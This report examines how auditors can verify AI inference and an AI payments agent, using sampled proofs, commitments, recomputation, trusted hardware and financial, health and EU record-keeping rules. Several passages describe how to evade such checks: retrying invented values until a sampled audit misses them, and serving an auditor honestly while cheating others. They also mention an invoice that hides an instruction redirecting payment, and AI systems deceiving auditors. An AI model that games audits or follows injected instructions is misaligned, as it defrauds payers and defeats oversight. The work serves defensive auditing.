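Proving every model call is expensive. Proving a random sample costs much less and, although most calls go unexamined, supports an estimate for all of them. With Sable, the broker would pay about $6,400 a month to prove all 100,000 of its model calls, but only about $19 to prove 300 chosen at random. If all 300 proofs verify, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 1 per cent of the month's calls departed from the registered model. Each check is also reliable, since a sound proof system, unlike a human reviewer, does not overlook half of the faults in the sample.

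The saving shrinks as faults become rarer. The auditor would need about 45,000 proofs, costing roughly $2,900, to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of five faulty calls.

### Commit first, then draw

Most combined designs follow the same three steps:

1. The operator commits to every item, such as all its model calls or all the intermediate values of one call.
2. A random value that the operator could not predict selects some of the items.
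3. The operator proves the selected items, or the auditor recomputes them.

The audit works only if the broker's supplier commits to its records before the 300 calls are selected. If the supplier knew the selection in advance, it could run the proper model for those calls and a cheaper one for the other 99,700. If it had not committed to its records, it could wait for the draw, run the proper model on the 300 prompts, and present the new results as the original ones.

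Committing to a whole run and checking only selected values is far faster than proving the whole run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that committing to all the intermediate values of a run by a 7-billion-parameter model takes 5.8 milliseconds. The operator then reveals selected values, which the verifier checks in about 12 milliseconds. However, the method's security rests on experimental evidence about how models' internal values differ, rather than cryptographic assumptions. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes commitments to a summary of the model's internal features, which add at most 2.1 per cent to the running time when the server handles 32 requests together.

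### Five proofs for 163 chunks

Lim and Yong sample parts of a single model run. Their system, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, divides the run into chunks, roughly two per layer. The values at each boundary are the output of one chunk and the input of the next, and the prover commits to all of them before the chunks to be proved are sampled. Proving a chunk then shows that its committed output follows from its committed input and the registered weights.

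The prover must always prove the first and last chunks, which connect the run to the prompt and the answer, so nobody can attach the proof to a different answer afterwards. But a dishonest prover can invent values in the middle of the run and calculate correctly from there, which leaves the first and last chunks valid.

Lim and Yong tested the system on Llama-2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, which they divided into 163 chunks. Committing to all the boundaries and proving five chunks took 1,259 seconds. The proof was 4.34 mebibytes, and verifying it took 46 seconds without access to the weights. Running the model took 48,706 seconds, or about 13.5 hours, because it used slow whole-number arithmetic on ordinary processors. This single run, with room for only eight tokens, shows that the method works at this scale but not that a service could use it.

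Three of the five chunks were chosen at random from the 161 in the middle. If exactly one of those 161 is false, the chance of selecting it is 3/161, or 1.9 per cent. Stronger proofs of the selected chunks would not raise this chance without an encoding that spreads the error. Proving 20 random chunks would raise it to 12.4 per cent. If eight chunks were false, a random 20 would include at least one of them 66 per cent of the time.

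Repeated audits help if the fault recurs. Suppose a supplier skips the same calculation in every run. The chance that k independent audits catch it is 1 − (1 − 3/161)ᵏ, which reaches 50 per cent after 37 audits and 95 per cent after 160. But if somebody tampered with only one payment instruction, the auditor has only one chance to catch it and will miss it 98 per cent of the time.

Lim and Yong also measured the cost of different sample sizes on one run of the much smaller TinyLlama, which has 47 chunks.

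| Random chunks proved, besides the two ends | Time to commit and prove | Chance of covering one false chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 s | 0% |
| 2 | 159.1 s | 4.4% |
| 5 | 276.8 s | 11.1% |
| 10 | 324.7 s | 22.2% |
| All 45 | 1,256.1 s | 100% |

Small samples are an inefficient way to find a fault in one chunk. Proving five random chunks takes more than a fifth of the time of a full proof but covers only a ninth of the run. In the time it takes to prove one run completely, the auditor could sample four or five runs. Even if all of them had the fault, she would have only about a 40 per cent chance of finding it, while the full proof would certainly find it. She would do better to prove a few randomly chosen runs in full. Sampling chunks makes more sense against a supplier that has replaced all the middle layers with something cheaper, because nearly every chunk is then false and checking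 two at random would almost certainly reveal the replacement. Each time in the table comes from a single measurement, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

The auditor can also sample values within a chunk or layer, as in *TensorCommitments* (2026). If a share ρ of a layer's values is wrong, and she selects that layer with probability p and checks k of its values, her chance of catching the fault is at least p × [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]. With p = 10 per cent, ρ = 5 per cent and k = 60, this is 9.5 per cent. Checking more values in the selected layers can raise this minimum only to 10 per cent, because the fault may be in a layer she did not select.

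Proving several requests together also saves money, since most of the work depends on the model's weights and not on the length of the text. Lim and Yong proved twelve short requests in 181.9 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for separate proofs. However, all twelve requests shared one draw of chunks, so an auditor who needs 160 independent audits needs 160 such batches, not 160 requests.

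Both researchers work for TrueOpen, which funded the study and plans to use the system in its own network. They describe the system's weaknesses in unusual detail. One is that they generated the setup values themselves, so they could know the trapdoor.

### Retrying until the sample misses the fault

The Fiat–Shamir transform derives the random choice of chunks from the prover's own commitments. This is unsafe for a small sample because a dishonest supplier can keep changing its invented values in private until the selection misses the false chunks.

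Lim and Yong tried this with GPT-2, a small model with 25 chunks between the two ends. Inventing the values at one boundary made two chunks false. An audit of ten random chunks should have caught this 65 per cent of the time. But an attacker who could retry needed only three attempts on average to pass, and never more than 16 in 200 trials. At 12.5 milliseconds per attempt, the longest run took 0.2 seconds, so the audit would not stop an attacker who used this method.

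In a full proof, retrying is hopeless because each attempt might succeed with a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰. Here it was 35 per cent.

The remedy is an outside random value, available only after the supplier has registered its commitments. The auditor can send a fresh random number, or both parties can agree in advance on a particular future value from a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. The supplier then has one chance to escape detection instead of unlimited chances.

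The supplier must also be unable to register more than one set of commitments for the same request. Otherwise, it could register 20 versions, wait for the beacon, and present whichever one passes. It could do the same if it were allowed to choose among past beacon values. The supplier may also refuse to produce a proof after an unfavourable draw and blame a technical failure. The auditor should record such refusals and allow a retry only with the original commitments and selection. Lim and Yong's software accepts an outside value, but whoever deploys it must build the service that registers commitments and enforces these rules.

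*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifiable random function to make the random draw in a network of independent computers. The function produces an unpredictable number and a proof that the number came from a particular key and input, so the party that assigns the work cannot secretly choose one that suits it.

A small chance of detection might still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Lim and Yong calculate that, with a 3/161 chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 54 times the gain from cheating. If the auditor checks only one request in ten, the minimum rises to 537 times, so a supplier that saves one cent on a call would have to face a penalty of more than $5. This reasoning applies to a company that weighs the penalty against the gain, but not to an agent acting on instructions hidden in an invoice.

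### Proving a random subset of requests

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) samples whole requests. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, and each answer arrives with a commitment to values that the model computed while writing it. She identifies herself and asks the provider for a proof only after she has received the answer and its commitment.

The system is meant for providers that use normal floating-point arithmetic, so an honest run will not match its check exactly. The check runs a high-precision version of the model on the same sequence of tokens and measures how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differ at each token, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For Llama 3 70B, the difference exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 per cent of tokens in honest runs, compared with 1.7 per cent when the provider used less precise 8-bit numbers and 11 per cent when it substituted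 an 8-billion-parameter model.

The auditor flags a request if too many of its tokens show a large difference. In tests on four models, this caught 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of requests run with 8-bit numbers. It caught at least 42 per cent, and usually more than 95 per cent, of requests answered by a smaller model.

Suppose a provider cheats on a share α of requests and each check recognises a dishonest one with probability d. Every audit then catches the provider with probability αd, and the number needed for a 95 per cent chance is

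N = log 0.05 / log(1 − αd).

With α = 10 per cent and d = 1 per cent, N is about 3,000 audits. This number does not depend on the provider's total traffic, so it is negligible for a service that answers billions of requests a day, but it would be 3 per cent of the broker's monthly calls.

The required number grows in inverse proportion to the share of dishonest requests.

| Share of dishonest requests | Audits needed if each check catches 1% | Audits needed if each check is certain |
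|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.005% (5 in 100,000) | 6 million | 60,000 |

Guo and colleagues assume that a cheating provider cheats on at least 10 per cent of requests, because cheating less often would not save much money. This is plausible for a provider that wants to cut its computing costs. The assumption is wrong for the broker's five payments without grants, because a thief may gain a great deal from a single payment.

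The 95 per cent figure also depends on treating one flag as enough to conclude that a provider cheated. To avoid accusing honest providers, Guo and colleagues tolerate up to three flags in a day's 3,000 audits. They expect this threshold to give them at least a 30 per cent chance each day of catching a provider that cheats on 10 per cent of requests, so the chance that it escapes for 30 days in a row is less than 1 in 40,000. They estimate that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 requests, but they extrapolated this from a few thousand honest ones.

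The paper presents the system as an alternative to trusted hardware, but the prototype ran the check on an ordinary processor inside an Intel TDX environment instead of producing mathematical proofs. The check took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request on a GPU. An auditor relying on this version would have to trust Intel and whoever has custody of the machine. Recording and committing to the values takes up at most about 1 per cent of an honest provider's capacity.

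The provider must also be unable to recognise the auditor, or it could serve her honestly and cheat everyone else. The broker could avoid this problem by auditing its own genuine requests. Every answer comes with a commitment, so the broker could choose which answers to audit at random after they arrive.

### Recomputing the answer

If the auditor has the model, she can recompute an answer instead of asking for a proof. But small rounding differences can change the next token, after which the rest of the answer may differ completely. Karvonen and colleagues solve this by having the checker follow the provider's answer and compare one token at a time.

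A language model gives every possible next token a score. In the sampling method studied, the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the checker knows the random seed, she can add the same random numbers. Suppose her totals are 7.30 for "approve" and 7.28 for "accept", and the provider's answer contains "accept". Rounding could easily cause this shortfall of 0.02, but would rarely cause one of 3. She averages the shortfalls over many tokens and compares that average with the average from runs she knows to be honest.

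In their tests, more than 98 per cent of an honest provider's tokens matched the checker's exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could identify a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Subtler changes, such as storing some intermediate values in 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The method is better suited to checking a supplier than a single payment. A slightly degraded model often chooses the same tokens as the original, and both may produce the same short payment instruction, so evidence of the degradation appears only over a larger batch of outputs.

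A second version compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. However, a provider could write any text, run the correct model over it, and submit genuine fingerprints. Those fingerprints would show that the model processed the text, but not that the model generated it.

To use the main method, the checker needs the model's weights, the exact sampling procedure, the random seed and a set of honest runs for comparison, so outsiders cannot use it on a model whose weights are secret. The honest runs must also come from similar equipment. When Karvonen and colleagues combined results from different types of GPU, the standard version of the test could no longer reliably detect a small change in one model's randomness setting, although averaging the results differently restored detection.

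An auditor can check without a seed by asking for answers with the randomness switched off. That would reveal an accidental fault, but a dishonest provider could run the proper model only for such requests.

Recomputing an answer is faster than generating it because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues say it is often three to five times as fast. Wang and colleagues claim a much larger saving, with checks needing about 1 per cent of the original computation. That seems optimistic as a general figure, since their formula counts only the tokens in the prompt, and the checker must process the answer too. Their system also relies on most verifiers in the network being honest. To discourage verifiers from approving everything without checking, it requires each one to submit randomly selected intermediate values from its own calculation.

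### Comparing cost and trust

Scaramuzza and colleagues compared full proofs, sampled proofs, TEEs and multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. The comparison is uneven because they measured only the two kinds of proof and took the figures for the other two methods from earlier studies.

For a simple model trained on income data, computing one output took 4.7 microseconds and proving it took 594 milliseconds. Proving one output in ten reduced the average time per output to 59 milliseconds, and proving one in a hundred reduced it to 5.7. At one in a thousand, the reported average was 1.5 milliseconds. The paper calls this four orders of magnitude below a full proof, but the difference is a factor of about 400. Each test had only 300 inputs, so a rate of one in a thousand would often select none. This probably explains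 why, for a second model, the reported time was lower with sampling than without any proofs.

Newer figures for language models vary widely. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) collects published proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token and slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times. Its own run of zkLLM took almost twice as long as zkLLM's developers had reported for a larger model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve, running on 32 processor threads, took 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens with the smallest GPT-2 model, or 6.5 seconds per token. Going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8, so short texts take longer per token. Solberg notes that zkLLM and FlashProve also hide the model's weights, while Sable does not, so their times are not directly comparable with Sable's even after adjusting for model size.

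Trusted hardware is much faster. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite runs of older image models in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary runs, and Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20 per cent for Nvidia's H100 GPU.

Multi-party computation is slow and requires a lot of communication. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a system that combines it with hidden test inputs and takes 22 seconds to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses two servers and is secure if both follow the protocol, even when each tries to learn the other's data. That protects confidential prompts, but it gives an auditor no assurance against a server that deviates from the protocol.

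| Method | Cost | What the auditor learns | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of every call | Usually 10 to 1,000 times the original computation | Each output is consistent with the registered model | The proof system, its equations and any setup |
| Proofs of a random sample | The same for each proved call, plus commitments for all | An upper limit on the share of wrong calls | The same, plus the random draw |
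| Recomputation of a sample | Less than the original computation | Whether a batch is consistent with the model | Whoever recomputes it, and the honest runs used for comparison |
| TEE | Roughly 5 to 115 per cent extra | Which program ran | The hardware maker and whoever has the machine |
| Multi-party computation | Seconds per token and up to gigabytes of data | A result computed without sharing the inputs | That the parties do not collude and, in many systems, that they follow the protocol |

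Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for occasional audits where the evidence must stay checkable for months. They prefer sampled proofs for busy services, and TEEs where the auditor trusts the hardware maker. The broker's auditor could use a TEE for every payment and ask for full proofs of a few hundred calls. A stolen attestation key would not help the supplier forge those proofs, so the auditor would still have a chance of detecting a widespread substitution.

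Some newer designs do not fit the table neatly. With *Maverick* (2026), a customer sends the heaviest calculations to a server and checks the results as they come back. This lets a laptop use a 400-billion-parameter model at 7 to 15 tokens per second, which is fast enough for everyday use. But the customer does the checking, so a later auditor would still need evidence she can verify herself.

### Whether the payment was allowed

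Nearly all of these designs check whether a supplier ran the right model correctly, not whether anybody approved a payment the model makes. If a hidden line in an invoice causes the model to pay a different account, every chunk of the run will still be valid, the recomputed tokens will match, and *IMMACULATE*'s test will detect nothing unusual.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) comes somewhat closer to checking agents. It compares an agent's recorded outputs with those from a later run on the same inputs, and proves only that the two are sufficiently similar. This takes 174 to 750 milliseconds, while proving a run of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 120 seconds. The proof does not cover the later run, so the auditor has to trust whoever performed it. A match suggests that the agent behaved as its declared model normally would, but both runs may have followed the same hidden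 instruction.

The broker can also commit to its payment records before the auditor selects payments at random. At the end of the month, it would publish digests of its log, the grant list and the supporting documents. The auditor would then use a beacon value to select payments from the bank's list, request the matching files, and check them for things a program cannot settle, such as whether an invoice was genuine.

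## What evidence do regulated sectors require?

The rules for finance, health care and AI discussed below require firms to keep certain records and give auditors or regulators the right to read them. None of them requires a computation proof or a hardware attestation. Suppose the broker with the payments agent is registered in the United States and also does business in the EU.

### Company audits

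The PCAOB's standards govern audits of registered US brokers as well as listed companies. Under *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, an auditor can test every item, specific items such as all payments above a certain amount, or a sample. A sample is enough if it provides sufficient evidence when combined with the auditor's other evidence. Testing every item may be appropriate when software can do it effectively, as it can when comparing 100,000 payments with a grant list.

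The PCAOB has updated AS 1105 and a related standard for auditors who analyse electronic data in this way. It says the changes apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so 2026 is the first year covered for firms that use the calendar year. The board wanted to reduce the risk that an auditor relying on such tools would sign a report without enough evidence.

An auditor who tests every payment still depends on the list of payments she starts with. When the company produced that information itself, she has to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure this, and check that it is detailed enough. A valid signature on the agent's log meets none of these requirements, because the company's own software wrote and signed the log.

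A separate paragraph of AS 1105 covers information that the company received electronically from outside and passed on to the auditor. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) gives cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders as examples. The bank's payment list would also qualify if the auditor got it from the broker. She would have to find out how the broker received and stored the file, and test either whether the broker had modified it or the controls over it.

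If the bank digitally signed the file, the auditor could use the bank's public key to check that nobody had altered it since. AS 1105 does not mention digital signatures, but they fit the first of the two options. She could also ask the bank for the list directly. The PCAOB regards evidence as generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable independent source and when the auditor obtains it herself.

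The benefit of a computation proof is less clear. Under AS 1105, an auditor can obtain evidence by reperformance, which means independently repeating a company's procedure or control. If she has the bank's list and the grants, she can run the matching program herself in seconds. A proof would help only if the broker had a good reason not to show her the files, and she would still need evidence that the hidden files were complete.

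The auditor might also need someone to explain the circuit. For specialists who work for the company, an appendix to AS 1105 requires the auditor to assess their skill and whether the company could influence their findings. The appendix excludes specialists in information technology, so it would probably not cover the broker's cryptographer.

According to the standard, evidence from watching a process is limited to the time of the observation, and people may carry out the process differently when they are watched. The PCAOB's example is staff counting stock, but an auditor who watches an agent in a staged test has the same problem.

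### Unalterable storage or an audit trail

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, specifies in Rule 17a-4 which records brokers must keep and for how long. The government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, is current to 16 July 2026. Brokers must keep their basic books, including a daily record of all cash received and paid out, for at least six years, and bank statements and business communications for at least three. All these records must be easily accessible for the first two years.

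The SEC used to require brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Under a rule change that took effect on 3 January 2023, brokers can instead use an ordinary system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. Compliance was required from 3 May 2023.

Suppose an employee changes the record of the courier's payment from 900 euros to 9,000. With unalterable storage, the system keeps the original entry and saves the new figure as a separate record. With an audit trail, the system must store when the change was made and, where applicable, who made it, and must be able to recreate the 900-euro entry. The rule does not specify whose identity the system should store if an agent made the change.

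A hash chain alone would not meet this requirement, because it would show that the entry had changed but nobody could recover the 900-euro figure from a digest. The rule mentions signatures among the information that an audit trail may need, but it does not mention computation proofs or hardware attestations. The broker may add these to its records but cannot use them in place of the records.

Rule 17a-4 also requires the storage system to check automatically that its processes for storing and retaining records are complete and accurate. This check covers only records that reach the system, so it would miss a payment that the harness never logged. The broker would still have broken the rules, since its daily record of cash must include every payment, but an examiner would need the bank statement to discover the omission.

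The SEC, the industry's self-regulatory bodies and state securities regulators can demand any stored record, and the broker must provide it immediately. The broker must also be able to supply records in human-readable form. A zero-knowledge proof that the hidden records comply would therefore not satisfy an examiner who asked to see them.

A senior manager or an unaffiliated third party must promise in writing to provide the records if the broker does not. The third party needs access to the records but does not write its own.

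### What US regulators say about AI agents

FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, applies its existing rules to AI agents. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. Supervisors can decide how much to review according to risk, so they do not have to check every message or transaction.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In the report, FINRA reminds firms that the rules are technology-neutral and that generative AI may affect their duties on supervision, communications and recordkeeping. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, firms exploring agents should consider whether they need further controls, including access restrictions, guardrails and tracking of the agent's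 actions.

Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, followed this up in January 2026 with the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. He warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and that complicated chains of reasoning can make their outcomes hard to trace. He also described six types of agent that firms had begun to explore, from fraud detection to trade execution. The post creates no new requirements and does not specify what an agent's log should contain or who should write it.

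Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, also said that AI does not change firms' supervisory duties, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He said FINRA wants firms to have people who are accountable for AI processes and look at the results. Valid proofs would not meet that expectation if nobody at the firm had examined what the agent was doing.

The SEC announced its examination priorities for the 2027 financial year on 23 October 2026. Examiners will look at how firms monitor the AI they use in back-office operations, trading and anti-money-laundering work, according to the National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine*. The SEC now calls AI "super intelligence". The broker's payments agent would probably count as back-office use.

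Examiners will also check whether firms' operations and controls match what they have told investors (National Law Review, *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*). If the broker advertises that a person approves every payment, an examiner can ask for the grants. The chance of such an examination in any one year may be small, because the SEC oversees more than 34,000 registrants and chooses which to examine based on risk (SEC, 2026).

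### Health records and clinical trials

The HIPAA Security Rule requires US hospitals, health insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information. They must also regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports. Each organisation chooses the format of its logs and the size of any sample. Compliance documentation must be kept for six years, but the rule does not expressly include raw logs in this requirement. The health department's Office for Civil Rights can examine an organisation's records.

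HIPAA also expects organisations to consider an electronic means of confirming that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed health information. A digest or signature could do this, although the rule names neither. If an agent opens 500 patient files to prepare appointments, the hospital needs a record of that activity, but a signature on the record would not show whether the agent had a legitimate reason to open each file.

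The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets more specific requirements for audit trails in 21 CFR Part 11, which covers electronic records that companies must keep under FDA regulations, for example for clinical trials and drug manufacturing. The rule requires secure, time-stamped audit trails that a computer generates independently of the operator. They must record when somebody creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. FDA inspectors may review and copy the trail. In 2003 guidance, the agency said it would use discretion in enforcing some of the rule's requirements, including those on audit trails.

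Part 11 defines a digital signature as one based on cryptographic methods that let others verify the signer's identity and the integrity of the data. When the people responsible for the records do not control access to the system, it calls for additional measures where necessary, such as encryption and digital signature standards. However, the computer that generates the audit trail usually belongs to the company under inspection. It may be independent of the employee using it, but it does not provide an independent record if the FDA suspects the company itself.

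### When a sample becomes a bill

Under Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover older and disabled people, and it pays more for patients with more serious diagnoses. Auditors take a sample of patients and check whether their medical records support the diagnoses that the insurer reported.

The government can reclaim the overpayments found in the sample, or it can extrapolate them to all the insurer's patients. Suppose auditors examine 200 of an insurer's 50,000 patients and find an average overpayment of $300, with a standard deviation of $1,200. Multiplying $300 by 50,000 gives $15 million. To protect insurers from an unlucky sample, a method that the Medicare agency published in 2012 uses the lower end of a 99 per cent confidence interval instead:

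300 − 2.576 × 1,200 / √200 = about $81 per patient.

The bill would then be about $4.1 million. If the auditors had examined 2,000 patients and found the same average and spread, the bill would be about $11.5 million. The cautious method thus gives the government a reason to draw larger samples.

In 2023 the agency issued a rule that allowed extrapolation for payments from 2018 onwards. Insurers objected that the agency had set its payment rates using data from traditional Medicare, which also contain unsupported diagnoses. The agency refused their request to adjust for those errors. The dispute was therefore largely about what counted as an overpayment, and a larger sample or a proof of the arithmetic could not have settled that question.

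In September 2025, a federal court in Texas vacated the rule in a case brought by the insurer Humana. It found that the agency had changed its reasons for refusing the adjustment without giving insurers a proper chance to comment. The court did not rule that extrapolation is statistically unsound. The extrapolation that the 2023 rule provided for now depends on a successful appeal or a new rule.

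Traditional Medicare has a separate system for auditing doctors and hospitals. By statute, its contractors may extrapolate from a sample only if there is a sustained or high level of payment error, or if earlier efforts to educate the provider have failed. An auditor of AI agents who wants to base a financial penalty on a sample would be wise to agree in the contract on the method and on what counts as an error.

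### The EU's AI Act and its missing standards

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must retain the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and authorities can request access to them. The Act does not require signatures or proofs for these logs, but it does not allow a firm to keep only a sample.

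These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amending regulation of July 2026. According to Zhao, they will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The broker's agent would probably not be high-risk, because paying suppliers is not an Annex III use. It would probably become high-risk if the broker also used it to decide whether individuals qualified for credit.

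Article 14, which has the same new dates, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limitations and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness.

Two standards are supposed to give more detail about logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, entered its current final-draft stage on 28 August 2026. The European one, prEN 18229-1, was still under approval on 29 September. Zhao had been unable to read either, so it is not yet clear whether they will require a record from a second writer.

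Zhao did read two other drafts. Neither creates a legal duty, and both leave important gaps. One, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident audit records for AI agents. Its minimum fields include the action requested but not the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could therefore show that the broker's agent made a payment but not whom it paid. The other, from NIST, covers documentation of models and datasets but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no field for an approval step.

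### What an assurance engagement adds

In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner examines a claim against set criteria and signs a conclusion. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for engagements on subjects other than past financial statements. This standard would suit a claim about an AI agent's conduct.

The practitioner first has to decide whether the criteria are suitable, which under ISAE 3000 means relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. If a payment rule lets the agent pay Keller Ltd twice under one grant, a proof would not expose the gap, but the practitioner should notice it and refuse the engagement unless the broker closes it.

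She must also be independent of the broker, which rules out certain financial and personal ties, and follow a professional code of ethics. The people who wrote a proof system's equations may have conflicts of interest, even though the system itself has none. If the broker's own developers left out a range check, the proof would not reveal their interest in the result.

Finally, the practitioner and her firm are responsible for the conclusion. Her professional body can discipline her, and clients can sometimes sue. She is expected to be sceptical and to investigate contradictions, such as an invoice from a supplier that has no telephone number. Even with a cryptographic proof, the auditor still has to decide what the verified statement means and whether it answers the right question.

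Even reasonable assurance, the higher level of assurance under ISAE 3000, is less than absolute. The auditor may examine a sample, miss a forged document, or hesitate to offend a client who pays her fee. She can use signatures and proofs as part of her evidence, and for large sets of records she probably should. Zhao does not regard verdicts on auditable claims as assurance opinions, partly because the method leaves out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence.

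### The case for signed evidence

The strongest argument for cryptographic evidence is that the rules otherwise rely heavily on the audited firm. Rule 17a-4 lets a broker write and store its own records, and an auditor may spend days testing the controls over them. If the bank signed each payment record when it executed the payment, the auditor could check 100,000 signatures automatically, without relying on those controls for the records' integrity.

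Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal as a warning about conventional tests. Its cars' software behaved differently under test conditions, and AI systems could deceive auditors in a similar way. Commitments made during real operation, with checks chosen later, make such deception harder, although a firm can still leave actions out.

Proofs can also preserve confidentiality. Scaramuzza and colleagues argue that regulators demand transparency while firms have to protect personal data and proprietary models. Their proofs let an auditor check a specific statement about a model without seeing the model, then use the result as one input when judging compliance.

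Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful to customers and business partners than to regulators such as the SEC, which already have the right to see the broker's records. The broker could prove to a client that every payment from her account stayed within the agreed limit, without revealing other clients' payments or the commercial terms in its records. The client would still need to know that the proof covered all the payments from her account, which she could check against her bank statement.

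### Whether any regulator has accepted a proof

No regulator or auditor appears to have publicly accepted a computation proof or a hardware attestation as evidence of what an AI agent did. Some rules recognise older cryptographic tools for narrower purposes. Part 11 recognises digital signatures. EU law presumes that a qualified electronic time stamp, issued by an approved provider, shows the correct time and that the data have not changed since. A court could therefore presume that the broker's log existed in its present form on 31 March, but not that it was complete or true.

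| Rule | Who may examine the evidence | Whether a sample is enough | Cryptographic evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS 1105 | The company's auditor | Yes, if it gives sufficient evidence | Unmentioned |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | The SEC, self-regulatory bodies and state regulators | The broker must keep every required record | Signatures mentioned, proofs unmentioned |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | FINRA and the SEC | Supervisors may review according to risk | Unmentioned |
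| HIPAA Security Rule | The health department | The rule requires regular review but sets no sample size | No method named for audit logs |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | The FDA | The audit trail must cover every change | Digital signatures allowed |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Competent authorities | The system must log automatically, not by sample | Unmentioned |

An auditor could use a cryptographic proof even if the standards don't mention it. Under AS 1105, auditors judge evidence by its relevance and reliability, so she would have to explain why the proof was relevant and why she trusted the system behind it. Being the first to do so would involve some professional risk, since no standard covers how to assess a circuit or a processor's signing key.

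### Records for the broker's payments agent

Rule 17a-4 already requires some of the records needed to audit the payments agent, but it does not mention the two that are specific to the agent.

| Record | Writer | Minimum period in Rule 17a-4 | What an examiner can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily record of cash paid out | The broker's accounting system | 6 years | Which payments the broker entered in its books |
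| Bank statements | The bank | 3 years | Which payments left the account |
| Messages to and from payees, with any approvals | The broker's mail system | 3 years | What the agent and the supplier told each other |
| Payment rule, if part of the compliance manual | The compliance staff | 3 years after last use | Which version applied |
| Grants | The authorisation server | Not named | Whether a person approved the payee and amount beforehand |
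| Agent's log, with model and harness versions | The harness | Not named | How the agent arrived at the payment |

The last two records may still fall under one of the rule's general categories. For instance, a grant might count as the approval of a communication, and the agent's log might contain messages that the broker has to keep. The broker should not rely on the narrowest reading of the rule, because without the grants nobody can show that a person approved the payments.

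The different retention periods create another problem, because the broker may discard its bank statements after three years but must keep its own record of payments for six. An examiner in the fifth year could read the broker's books but not use its files to test whether they were complete. The broker should keep the bank's list, the grants and the agent's log for six years as well. It should also store the random numbers and software needed to check any commitments or proofs.

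If the harness's supplier stores required records on its own servers, it must file a written undertaking with the SEC about access to them. The broker remains responsible for the records either way, so it should make sure it can retrieve them without the supplier's help, particularly if the supplier might go out of business or become a party to a dispute about what the agent did.

The SEC, FINRA and state regulators could examine these records, and the broker's financial auditor could test them for the annual audit. But they might not check whether every payment had a grant, because regulators choose their own priorities and the auditor is mainly concerned with the financial statements. The broker could commission an ISAE 3000 engagement to check this specifically. Rule 17a-4 gives a customer no right to inspect the broker's records, so she would have to negotiate access, a copy of the ISAE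 3000 report or a proof in her contract.
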